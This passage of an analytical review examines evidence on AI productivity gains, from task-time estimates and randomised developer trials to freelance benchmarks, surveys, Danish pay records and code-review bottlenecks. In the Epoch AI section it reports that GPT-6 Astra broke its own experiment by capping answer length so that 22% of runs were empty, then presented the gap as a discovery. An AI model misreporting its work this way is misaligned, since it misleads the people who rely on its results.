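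METR objects that each O*NET task covers many different tasks, and that people bring Claude the ones it speeds up most. For example, one O*NET task is preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". Tamkin and McCrory found that AI saves 87% of the time on the documents of this kind that people bring to Claude.

Suppose a secretary spends ten hours a week on such documents. Two hours go on memos, which Claude can draft from notes. The other eight go on invoices and statements, which Claude doesn't speed up because they depend on the company's accounting system. Anthropic's method would apply the 87% to all ten hours and predict that the work now takes 1.3 hours. It would actually take 8.3 hours, a speed-up of 1.2 times instead of nearly 8.

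The secretary might also start writing more memos because each one now takes so little time. The category could then still take ten hours a week, the same share of the secretary's time that Anthropic assumes in its calculation. METR points out that if people shift enough towards the fastest tasks in each category, the conversations can show an enormous speed-up with almost no gain in value. Weighting by the tasks people did before AI would normally give a lower bound on that gain, but METR thinks selection within categories makes Anthropic's figure an overestimate. Anthropic's later adjustments for elasticity don't solve the problem, since they still apply one speed-up to everything in a category.

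Some direct evidence of this kind of selection comes from programmers. In an update on its trials of AI coding tools, METR (2026) reported that some developers had changed the types of tasks they attempted, choosing ones that suited AI agents. This confirms that the problem exists, but not how large it is in other occupations. To find out, someone would have to time a random sample of the secretary's documents, including those not given to a chatbot.

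### New uses and better models

Defenders of larger estimates reply that a fixed list of tasks misses most of what a new technology is for. If nobody did a task before AI, it has no weight in the calculation, however useful it becomes. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. Tamkin and McCrory's estimate also excludes faster scientific research and can't account for how companies will reorganise, although they note that reorganisation brought the largest gains from electricity and computing.

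The reply is right that the weight shouldn't be zero, but using today's mix of tasks would overstate the gain. Cunningham imagines a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Before the price falls, people spend almost nothing on gold, so weighting by their old spending shows almost no gain. If they later spend 1% of their income on cheap gold, weighting by their new spending makes them look twice as rich, because that much gold would once have cost their entire income. The true gain is somewhere in between, and calculating it requires knowing how much gold people would buy at each price between the old one and the new one.

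Both estimates also leave out future improvements in AI. Tamkin and McCrory assume that models, and people's skill in using them, stay the same for ten years, and suggest that their figure could be an approximate lower bound. Skill does seem to be improving. Anthropic (2026) found in March that more experienced users attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get successful answers. This may partly reflect who keeps using Claude, since people with suitable work have more reason to stay. METR disputes the 1.8 points as an estimate of what today's models could do, and future progress wouldn't answer that objection.

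The further gain from better models depends on whether they mainly do the same work faster or take on more of it. At an elasticity of 0.5, a fivefold speed-up on 11% of work raises output by 13%. Making the same work 100 times faster increases that gain to 23%, while extending the fivefold speed-up to 22% of work increases it to 30%. At an elasticity of 1, the extra speed produces the larger gain, 66% compared with 42% for the wider coverage.

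## Controlled trials of AI on real work

Tamkin and McCrory had to rely on Claude's guesses about how long a task takes with and without AI, but a randomised trial can measure both. Researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or for which tasks, so any consistent difference in the results should come from the AI. The results range from AI cutting the time taken by more than half to increasing it by a fifth, depending on the people, the work and what the researchers measured.

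### Early trials

The first trials used AI tools from 2022 and 2023 and mostly found large gains. Noy and Zhang (2023) studied professional writing, Peng and colleagues (2023) studied a single programming task, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) studied management consultants. Cui and colleagues (2024) followed software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and counted their pull requests (sets of code changes sent for review).

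| Trial | Participants | Work | What chance decided | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | About 450 professionals with degrees | Short documents, such as press releases | Who could use ChatGPT for the second of two tasks | 40% less time, 18% higher quality |
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelance programmers | A basic web server | Who could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code | 56% less time |
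| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | 18 tasks that suited AI, and a business case that didn't | Who could use GPT-4 | 12% more of the suitable tasks finished, with 40% higher quality; right answers to the business case 19 points less often |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers | Their normal jobs, over several months | Who could use GitHub Copilot | 26% more pull requests |

*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) notes that in Noy and Zhang's trial, ChatGPT mostly replaced people's effort on rough drafts instead of adding to their skills. Replacing effort this way can lead to worse work. In the consultants' business case, GPT-4 quickly produced a plausible answer, and some consultants accepted it when they would have done better alone.

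*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) explains why the programming results are hard to apply to ordinary software work. Peng's web server was a very basic exercise, probably similar to much of the code that AI models learn from. Cui and colleagues studied real work but measured output by counting pull requests, and a developer can double that count without doing more work by splitting one change into two requests.

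### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker and colleagues at METR designed a trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

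Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. Because developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, nobody could make AI look better by splitting a task in two afterwards. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time. All developers reported the time they spent on each task, including any corrections that a reviewer asked for.

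They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI and 110 without, which took two hours each on average. METR's measure of the effect was

S = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

METR found that developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw average times differ by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and METR adjusted for that. The task speed-up was therefore 1/1.19, or 0.84.

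The developers had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had reduced it by 20%. METR estimated that AI had increased it by about 19%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers predicted fairly accurately which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6, so their mistake was specific to the effect of AI.

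To find out where the time went, Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings, about every ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work.

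The developers spent only 4% of their time on AI-assisted tasks waiting for the AI to respond. If the model had answered instantly, a task would still have taken about 14% longer than without AI. Some of the idle time may also have been waiting, so the remaining slowdown could be a little smaller, but a model that thought faster and made the same mistakes would have helped these developers little.

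Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the code. The trial had 16 developers, too few to establish how much each of these mattered. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These findings count against the common objection that the developers were slower because they were inexperienced with the tools.

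One possible explanation for the slowdown, though the evidence for it is unclear, is that AI led people to do more than the task required. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code with AI per hour of predicted task time. Adjusted for the 19% increase in time taken, that is roughly 24% more code per hour worked. A study that counted lines of code would therefore have found a productivity gain on the same tasks, whereas METR measured completion time and found a loss.

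The trial is good evidence that developers can misjudge AI's effect on their own speed, even after weeks of using it. It is much weaker evidence of how AI affects programmers in general, because its participants were unusually hard to help. Becker and colleagues note that their result is consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they thought better models might soon speed up even this group.

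### When developers won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see whether that had happened. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects worked on more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a slowdown.

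METR considers these figures a poor guide to AI's real effect, mainly because the trial missed some developers and tasks. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, because they might be randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

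Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each without AI and 4% less with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. If the developer submits only the nine, the trial will measure a saving of 4%. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and about 19 with it, a saving of 49%. But the developer doesn't necessarily get twice as much valuable work done. If they would never have spent 20 hours on the tenth task, it may be a Cadillac task, and making them do it by hand in a trial would overstate AI's value to them.

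The trial also had trouble measuring time, because some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited. For example, a developer who needs two hours for a task without AI might use agents to work on three tasks side by side and finish them all after three hours. Each task takes three hours from start to finish, but the developer completes an average of one task an hour. Depending on whether the developer reports three hours per task or one, the trial would show that AI increased task time by 50% or cut it in half. Timing tasks individually works for measuring the benefit of a faster worker, but it can miss the benefit of having more copies.

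METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was helping these developers more by early 2026 than a year before. The change for the returning developers, from 19% more time to 18% less, also suggests an increase, but the two confidence intervals overlap and six of the original 16 developers did not return. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

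### Trials in which the researchers choose the task

METR listed several ways around the problem, including running shorter, better-paid experiments or randomly choosing which developers use AI for all their work. A simpler option is to give everyone the same task, so that participants can't withhold tasks they prefer to do with AI. Two trials from later in 2026 do this. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) had people make a standard series of edits to the design of a social media interface in moderated sessions. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants did a short exercise resembling office work and could earn up to 25,000 pesos in gift cards, depending on how well they did. The researchers randomly gave some of them an assistant based on ChatGPT to compare its effect on people with more and less education.

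Exercises like these allow a fair comparison, but they remove much of what slowed down METR's developers. The instructions contain everything participants need to know, and no participant has five years' experience with the exercise. The results apply best to short tasks that someone unfamiliar with the project could do.

People assigned to work without AI can use a chatbot anyway, which makes the measured time saving too small. If AI cuts a task from 60 minutes to 30, and 30% of the control group uses it, that group averages 51 minutes and the measured saving is 41% instead of 50%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking that one group used the AI and the other didn't, and giving both the same screen apart from the AI features. It also warns that access to AI may make people more motivated. Researchers can't hide from participants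 whether they have a chatbot, so they can't fully separate the effect of its help from the effect of that motivation.

### Work that a client has to accept

All of these trials count saving part of the time on a task as a benefit of AI. But an animation that is two-thirds right may be worth nothing to the client who commissioned it. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can deliver finished work. Each agent gets a real freelance project with the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. No human works alongside the AI, and the study isn't a randomised trial.

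Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a test made up of 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours each. When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. Less than eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Claude Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

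A success rate of 15.8% limits how much time a client could save, however fast the model is. Suppose Fable 5 attempts every project and a professional redoes the ones it fails from scratch. Even if the model worked instantly and checking took no time, the professional would still do about 84% of the work, so the speed-up could be at most a factor of 1.19. At the original success rate of 2.5%, the limit was a factor of 1.03.

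The financial margin is just as narrow. The projects totaled $144,000, or $600 each. Trying Fable 5 first would save about $95 per project on average, but the Center for AI Safety allowed spending of up to $150 per attempt. Not every attempt reached that limit, but the client would also have to pay someone to inspect the results. A freelancer who used the same model as an assistant might do better, since a rejected draft can still contain useful parts.

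The agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each draft so that the first could revise it. The failures still included a ring design with crude prongs. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

That makes checking hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models' work. It was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human judges passed 6.3%. A judge has to open the design files in the right program and inspect them to catch a fake render. Today's agents are still poor at this.

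Long projects were no harder for the agents than short ones. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A single thinking speed therefore describes them badly, because they are many times faster than people on the projects they can do, and their speed hardly matters on the others. Running more copies may not help much either. If each attempt by Fable 5 had an independent 15.8% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 40% of the time, but three copies of a model that can't transcribe music will all fail at it.

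### Trying to automate a research group

Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score on the Remote Labor Index or GDPval wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Their employer, Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own work, which is messier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt, with no human help, and was given its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get.

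In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee. The paper counts this as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work the two models produced. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

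Meeting 65% of the requirements could save a lot of time or almost none. If checking the work takes 27% as long as doing it, as in GDPval, and fixing the rest takes 35% of the original time, the employee finishes 1.6 times faster. If the missing parts are the hard ones and take 70% of the original time, the speed-up is only 1.03 times. Hong and colleagues suspect that the requirements the models met were the easier ones. The models could suggest promising research topics, for example, but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

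Epoch AI repeated the test in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two in the title, which lead its overall index of AI capabilities. The test covers a single small employer, which judges the work itself. The list of tasks also shrinks as AI improves. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Results on the remaining tasks therefore understate how much of the original list AI can do. METR's second trial had a similar problem, because it lost the tasks on which AI helped most.

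### Reviewers, new tasks and whole firms

METR's trials timed the developer who wrote the code, including any corrections after review, but not the colleague who reviewed it. If AI saves the author 22 minutes on a two-hour task, but the reviewer then needs 25 minutes instead of 10, the project saves only 7 minutes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites records from 22,000 developers that suggest reviewing does take longer in practice. The records come from Faros, a company that sells software for tracking developers' work. Individual developers were producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and failures per pull request had grown several times faster than their output. Faros's figures don't come from a trial, so other changes at these companies may explain part of these increases.

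Trials also fix the list of tasks, which makes them reliable but limits what they can measure. METR's first trial measured something close to uplift on old tasks. Some developers in the second trial had switched to tasks that suited AI agents, and comparing times can't show whether the new work is worth more. Comparing times also misses differences in quality. Some developers said their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. These differences can affect how much time other people later spend on the code.

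A comparison between colleagues can even overstate their employer's gain. In a trial like Cui's, developers with Copilot send more pull requests to the reviewers both groups share. Developers without it may then wait longer for reviews and finish less. This would widen the gap between the groups, but part of that gap would be output the company had lost. To measure the effect on a firm's output, researchers would have to randomly assign AI to whole firms, or at least to self-contained divisions, and follow them long enough to see what they sell.

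## What workers report and what workplace records show

Few researchers can randomise whole firms, so most evidence about ordinary workplaces comes from asking workers how much AI helps them, or from records that employers and governments already keep. The gains look smaller for output than for speed, and smaller still for pay. Technical workers say that AI makes them three times as fast, customer support staff resolved 15% more problems an hour with an AI assistant, and Danish chatbot users have had no detectable rise in pay. These results cover different people, tools and years, so the gaps between them don't measure how much of a speed-up a firm fails to turn into output or pay.

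### Three ways to ask about value

The threefold gain in speed comes from METR's 2026 survey, which asked people how long their tasks would have taken without AI. For value, where the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, METR used three questions about the same month of work:

- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
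- what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI.

METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers about months and the answers about fractions, though the two should match. Someone who would have needed two months without AI, for example, should also say that they would have delivered half the value in one. The question about copies didn't produce clearly larger numbers, although METR expected it to because several people sharing one person's work lose time coordinating. Changing the wording moves the median gain from 40% to 100%, almost as big a difference as respondents reported between 2025 and 2026.

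For one of the value questions, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and respondents forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speed-up that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting while AI was slowing them down. If people exaggerate by the same proportion every year, the trend is still right, but their errors may change as the tools improve.

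The sample is also unusual. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though its staff and contacts responded at a much higher rate. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to finish a long survey. METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more accurate or only more cautious.

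METR examined the responses of the seven people who gave at least two answers claiming that value had increased 10 times or more. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described results that didn't fit METR's sense of what AI agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. None of the seven cases supported a tenfold gain in value, but we would expect the most exaggeration in extreme answers, so the median could still be about right.

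Records of people's sessions with an AI agent avoid some of the problems of relying on workers' memory. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven METR technical staff worked about 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they did with Claude Code in January 2026. Running more agents at once may explain some of the higher figures. The analysis covers only tasks that people chose to give the agent, and its author considers the result a soft upper bound on the true gain.

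### Executives and sales per employee

METR recommends that AI companies ask managers about the value their employees produce, since managers may be less biased than the employees themselves. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives reported that it had no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

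NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, gives the average productivity gain as 0.29%. Executives expected another 1.4% over the next three years. U.S. executives expected about 2.3%, while U.S. employees expected 0.9%.

Central banks helped recruit the executives in three of the four countries, and the samples represent ordinary firms far better than METR's does. But Yotzov and colleagues defined labour productivity as sales per employee, which can miss real gains. If an accounting firm uses AI to complete 10% more audits with the same staff, but competition forces it to cut its fees by 10%, its sales per employee fall by 1%. Executives might also fail to notice a gain of 1% over three years, or to recognise AI as the cause.

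The firms also used AI lightly. Executives averaged 1.5 hours a week with it, and employees in a companion US survey averaged 1.8. METR's respondents included many people who worked with a coding agent every week, so METR's survey and the survey of executives could each be accurate for the group it covered.

Other executives are more positive. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) reports labour productivity gains from a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, with the largest gains in finance and high-skill services. The *AI Survey Appendix*, which describes data from The CFO Survey of American companies, puts the average gain from AI investment at 1.8% in 2025, with 3.0% expected in 2026. The 2025 figure is about six times the average in *Firm Data on AI*, even though it covers one year instead of three. Differences in the firms and the questions may explain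 much of the gap. All of these percentages are small compared with the 40% to 100% that METR's respondents reported for themselves.

The typical firm in the CFO data had also spent little on AI. The median company had revenue of $46 million and planned to invest $35,000 in 2026, less than 0.1% of revenue. Large effects on the whole firm would be surprising at that level of spending, whatever AI does for its heaviest users.

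### Support staff who got an AI assistant at different times

Researchers can use a company's records instead of people's impressions, especially if the company gives some workers a tool before others. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support staff, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. Their employer introduced an AI assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and staff could edit or ignore its suggestions.

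Workers had to attend a training session before getting the assistant, and only two people ran the sessions. Managers also avoided sending a whole team at once, so colleagues doing the same job got the assistant at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how workers' results changed after they got it with the results of people who didn't have it yet. Managers chose the order, which could bias the comparison if they sent weaker or stronger staff first, but the estimates were similar for 22 people the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot.

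The assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The 15% figure comes from the version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in 2025, while Acemoglu used an earlier estimate of 14%. Customer satisfaction didn't change, and the share of chats that ended with a solution rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

Individual chats shortened by 8.5%, from 43 minutes to about 39, which alone would let a worker handle about 9% more chats in the same time. Most of the remaining gain came from handling several chats at once, so a study that measured only the length of individual chats would have missed over a third of the improvement.

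The least skilled fifth of the staff resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and did slightly worse on quality. New staff gained the most. People with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as people with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The developers had trained the system on past chats and marked which ones came from top performers, so beginners could learn those performers' methods from its suggestions. When the software failed and gave no suggestions, people who had been using it still did better than before they got it.

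Faster suggestions would probably have added little, because staff still had to diagnose the fault and wait for the customer to try each solution. The gain also depends on how many beginners a company employs, which is one reason not to apply the 15% to every workplace.

The company didn't necessarily produce 15% more, because better support doesn't give customers more faults to report. With the same number of problems, the company could cut staff hours by 13%, answer customers sooner or give staff more time between chats. The data don't include wages or the company's demand for labour, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't tell what happened to the saving.

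This assistant came out about two years before ChatGPT. A current model might handle many of the chats without a person, so the study could greatly understate what a support department can save today. Its finding that beginners gain most might not hold if that happened, because the easiest chats to automate may be the ones beginners learn from.

### Danish pay and hours

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tests whether time savings lead to higher pay by linking Danish tax records to survey answers from about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. All worked in one of 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect early, including software development, teaching, accounting and law. The paper updates an earlier version titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* and follows pay and hours up to December 2024.

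About three-quarters of the people who had used a chatbot at work said it saved them time, but the average saving was only about 3% of working hours, or 14 minutes in an eight-hour day. Many people used chatbots too rarely to save more. Humlum and Vestergaard count a reported saving of 15 to 60 minutes as 37.5 minutes, and a saving of more than an hour as 90 minutes. Saving 37.5 minutes once a week amounts to 1.6% of working time, while saving 90 minutes every day amounts to 19%.

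Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users in the same occupation. The difference was about 9% where employers encouraged chatbots and 4% where they didn't, but it existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Since then, the earnings and recorded hours of users and non-users have changed by almost exactly the same amount. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They also detected no rise in pay among daily users, or among people who reported saving more than an hour per day of use.

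This result is compatible with a real gain in output for the average user. If someone spent all of the 3% time saving on extra work and the employer passed on half the benefit, their pay would rise by 1.5%, which the study can't rule out. The result is harder to explain for the heaviest users. They may overestimate the time they save, their employers may keep the benefit, or they may accept easier work instead of higher pay.

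Hours and pay are also indirect measures of output. A salaried employee who finishes a report early usually stays at work, so recorded hours don't fall. Humlum and Vestergaard had company financial data only up to 2022, so they couldn't test whether firms using chatbots produced or sold more. Because they compared users with non-users, they could also have missed an effect that reached both groups equally, though several checks suggest that any such effect on pay was small.

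The records did show that chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers'. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work, or people who had just changed jobs may have found chatbots more useful. If chatbots did help, some of the benefit came from doing different work, and timing the old tasks would not measure that benefit.

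The records end before coding agents became common. Survey respondents mostly described chatbots that answered questions and drafted text, and ChatGPT was by far the most popular. The 3% saving therefore probably understates what the same people could save in late 2026. Their pay may still not have caught up, since heavier use in 2024 didn't raise pay either.

### Where a saved hour goes

Humlum and Vestergaard also asked people who had saved time how they used it.

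| Occupation | Working time saved, all users | More of the same tasks | Other tasks | Breaks | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 6.1% | 34% | 86% | 9% | 8% |
| Software development | 5.6% | 37% | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| Customer service | 3.0% | 37% | 78% | 9% | 8% |
| Office clerks | 2.2% | 29% | 86% | 5% | 5% |
| Teaching | 0.7% | 15% | 85% | 10% | 4% |
| All 11 occupations | 3.0% | 29% | 85% | 7% | 6% |

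The last four columns give the share of people who chose each answer, and many chose more than one. They don't show how people divided the saved minutes. Someone who spent 50 minutes of a saved hour on a break and 10 on email could have chosen both breaks and other tasks. People may also be reluctant to admit taking longer breaks, even in a confidential survey.

More of the same work adds to output only if somebody wants it. Customers won't necessarily read more posts just because a marketing department writes twice as many. Spending the saved time on other tasks is more promising, because most people have useful work they never get round to. If an employee was already dividing the day sensibly, a few more minutes on another task should be worth about as much as a few more minutes on the old one.

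However, some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. Among chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the tools, 8% had taken on new tasks because of them. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots or provided training or a company version, the share was about 17%. Around 35% of the new tasks involved reviewing the output or making sure its use was ethical and legal, and another 26% involved fitting the tools into existing work. Most of the rest involved producing drafts, ideas or analysis.

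Saving time for one person can also create work for another. About 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of chatbots, largely monitoring and responding to students' use of them. A student who finishes an essay in ten minutes with a chatbot may report a large time saving, while the teacher spends longer checking whether the student wrote it. Surveys that cover only users' own time leave out this extra work.

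Leisure benefits the worker but doesn't add to the firm's output. If someone finishes their work an hour early and spends the hour reading the news at their desk, the firm records the same output and hours as before, so its measured labour productivity doesn't change.

Even when workers spend the time they save on more work, their firm may not deliver more to customers. Suppose an employee saves an hour writing an advertising campaign, then spends 20 minutes checking the draft and 40 minutes starting the next campaign. A company lawyer has to approve both, and can review two campaigns a week. If the lawyer was already fully occupied, the second campaign joins a queue and the firm publishes no more than before, even though the employee saved time and did extra work.

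### When more code reaches the reviewers

Software companies keep detailed records of each step between writing code and releasing it, so the queue is easier to see there. In the GitHub records that Demirer and colleagues studied, code increased 17-fold but releases only 1.3-fold. Each package of changes contained about six times as much code as before, and each release about 13 times as much, which gives a rough idea of the load on later steps.

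A 1.3-fold increase is what Amdahl's law would predict if writing code had been about a quarter of the work behind a release and had become 17 times faster:

1 / (0.25/17 + 0.75) ≈ 1.31

If AI wrote the code instantly, the speed-up would rise only to 1.33 times. The real share of time spent on coding may differ, since AI often writes longer code for the same job and developers may put more into each release. But the calculation shows how a huge increase in code could make releases only a little more frequent, and why a faster model would barely change that.

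On an imaginary team, developers write 20 changes a week, and reviewers have 25 hours a week to check them at an hour each. If AI doubles the number of changes to 40, the reviewers can approve only 25, so output rises by 25% and the backlog grows by 15 changes a week. If the new changes are also longer and take 75 minutes each to review, the team completes 20 a week, the same as before AI.

The team could ask its developers to spend some of their saved time reviewing. Suppose the developers have 100 hours a week in total, and each change used to take five hours to write but now takes two and a half. Reviewing takes another hour and a quarter, so each change needs three and three-quarter hours. If everyone could do both jobs equally well, the team's 125 hours, including the reviewers' 25, would be enough for 33 changes a week, two-thirds more than the original 20. In practice, only people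 who know the project well can review difficult changes, and those people may already be the reviewers.

The company records from Chen and Stratton and from Faros show the same pressure on reviewers. Reock's *AI-assisted engineering* is a report for the first quarter of 2026 from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity. Reock concludes that factors other than AI still outweigh AI's benefits. He also reports that designers and product managers are contributing more code, which would add to the reviewers' work unless those people review code too.

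Failed tests can send work back to review. If 10% of changes fail their tests after review and have to be reviewed and tested again, each finished change needs 1.11 reviews on average. If the failure rate rises to 30%, each needs 1.43, which is 29% more reviewing, not counting the time developers spend on repairs.

Coding agents still accounted for a small part of this activity in early 2026. In February, METR put Claude Code's share of the changes saved on GitHub at about 4%. Agents have improved since then, and older delivery records may understate how much they help now, particularly if companies also use them for reviewing and testing. In the imaginary team, halving the longer review time from 75 minutes to about 38 would let the same reviewers approve all 40 changes. Output would then double, provided they still caught as many faults.

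## AI laboratories: from faster coding to faster research

AI companies use their own coding agents heavily, and Anthropic has published enough about the results to estimate how much faster coding speeds up the improvement of its models. Its engineers produce about 8 times as much code as they did before the agents arrived. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that much extra code would make researchers about 2.8 times as productive, and Anthropic's models would improve about 1.5 times as fast. METR later examined the company's private data and estimated that its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The two estimates cover different periods, and both are very uncertain. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly accelerated its research.

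### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The introduction uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline for the same figure. The choice of baseline probably makes little difference, because output per engineer stayed flat for four years and only began to climb in 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few per cent before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025.

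Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without regard to quality. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited the company's figures, which came out days after it filed to go public.

The company had also polled 130 people on its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

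Outsiders were more sceptical. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.55 and thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

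AI helps with some parts of research much more than others. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and had its models suggest alternatives. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Researchers who are stuck could benefit from asking Claude, but they would give up many good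 decisions if they always followed its advice.

### From code to researcher uplift

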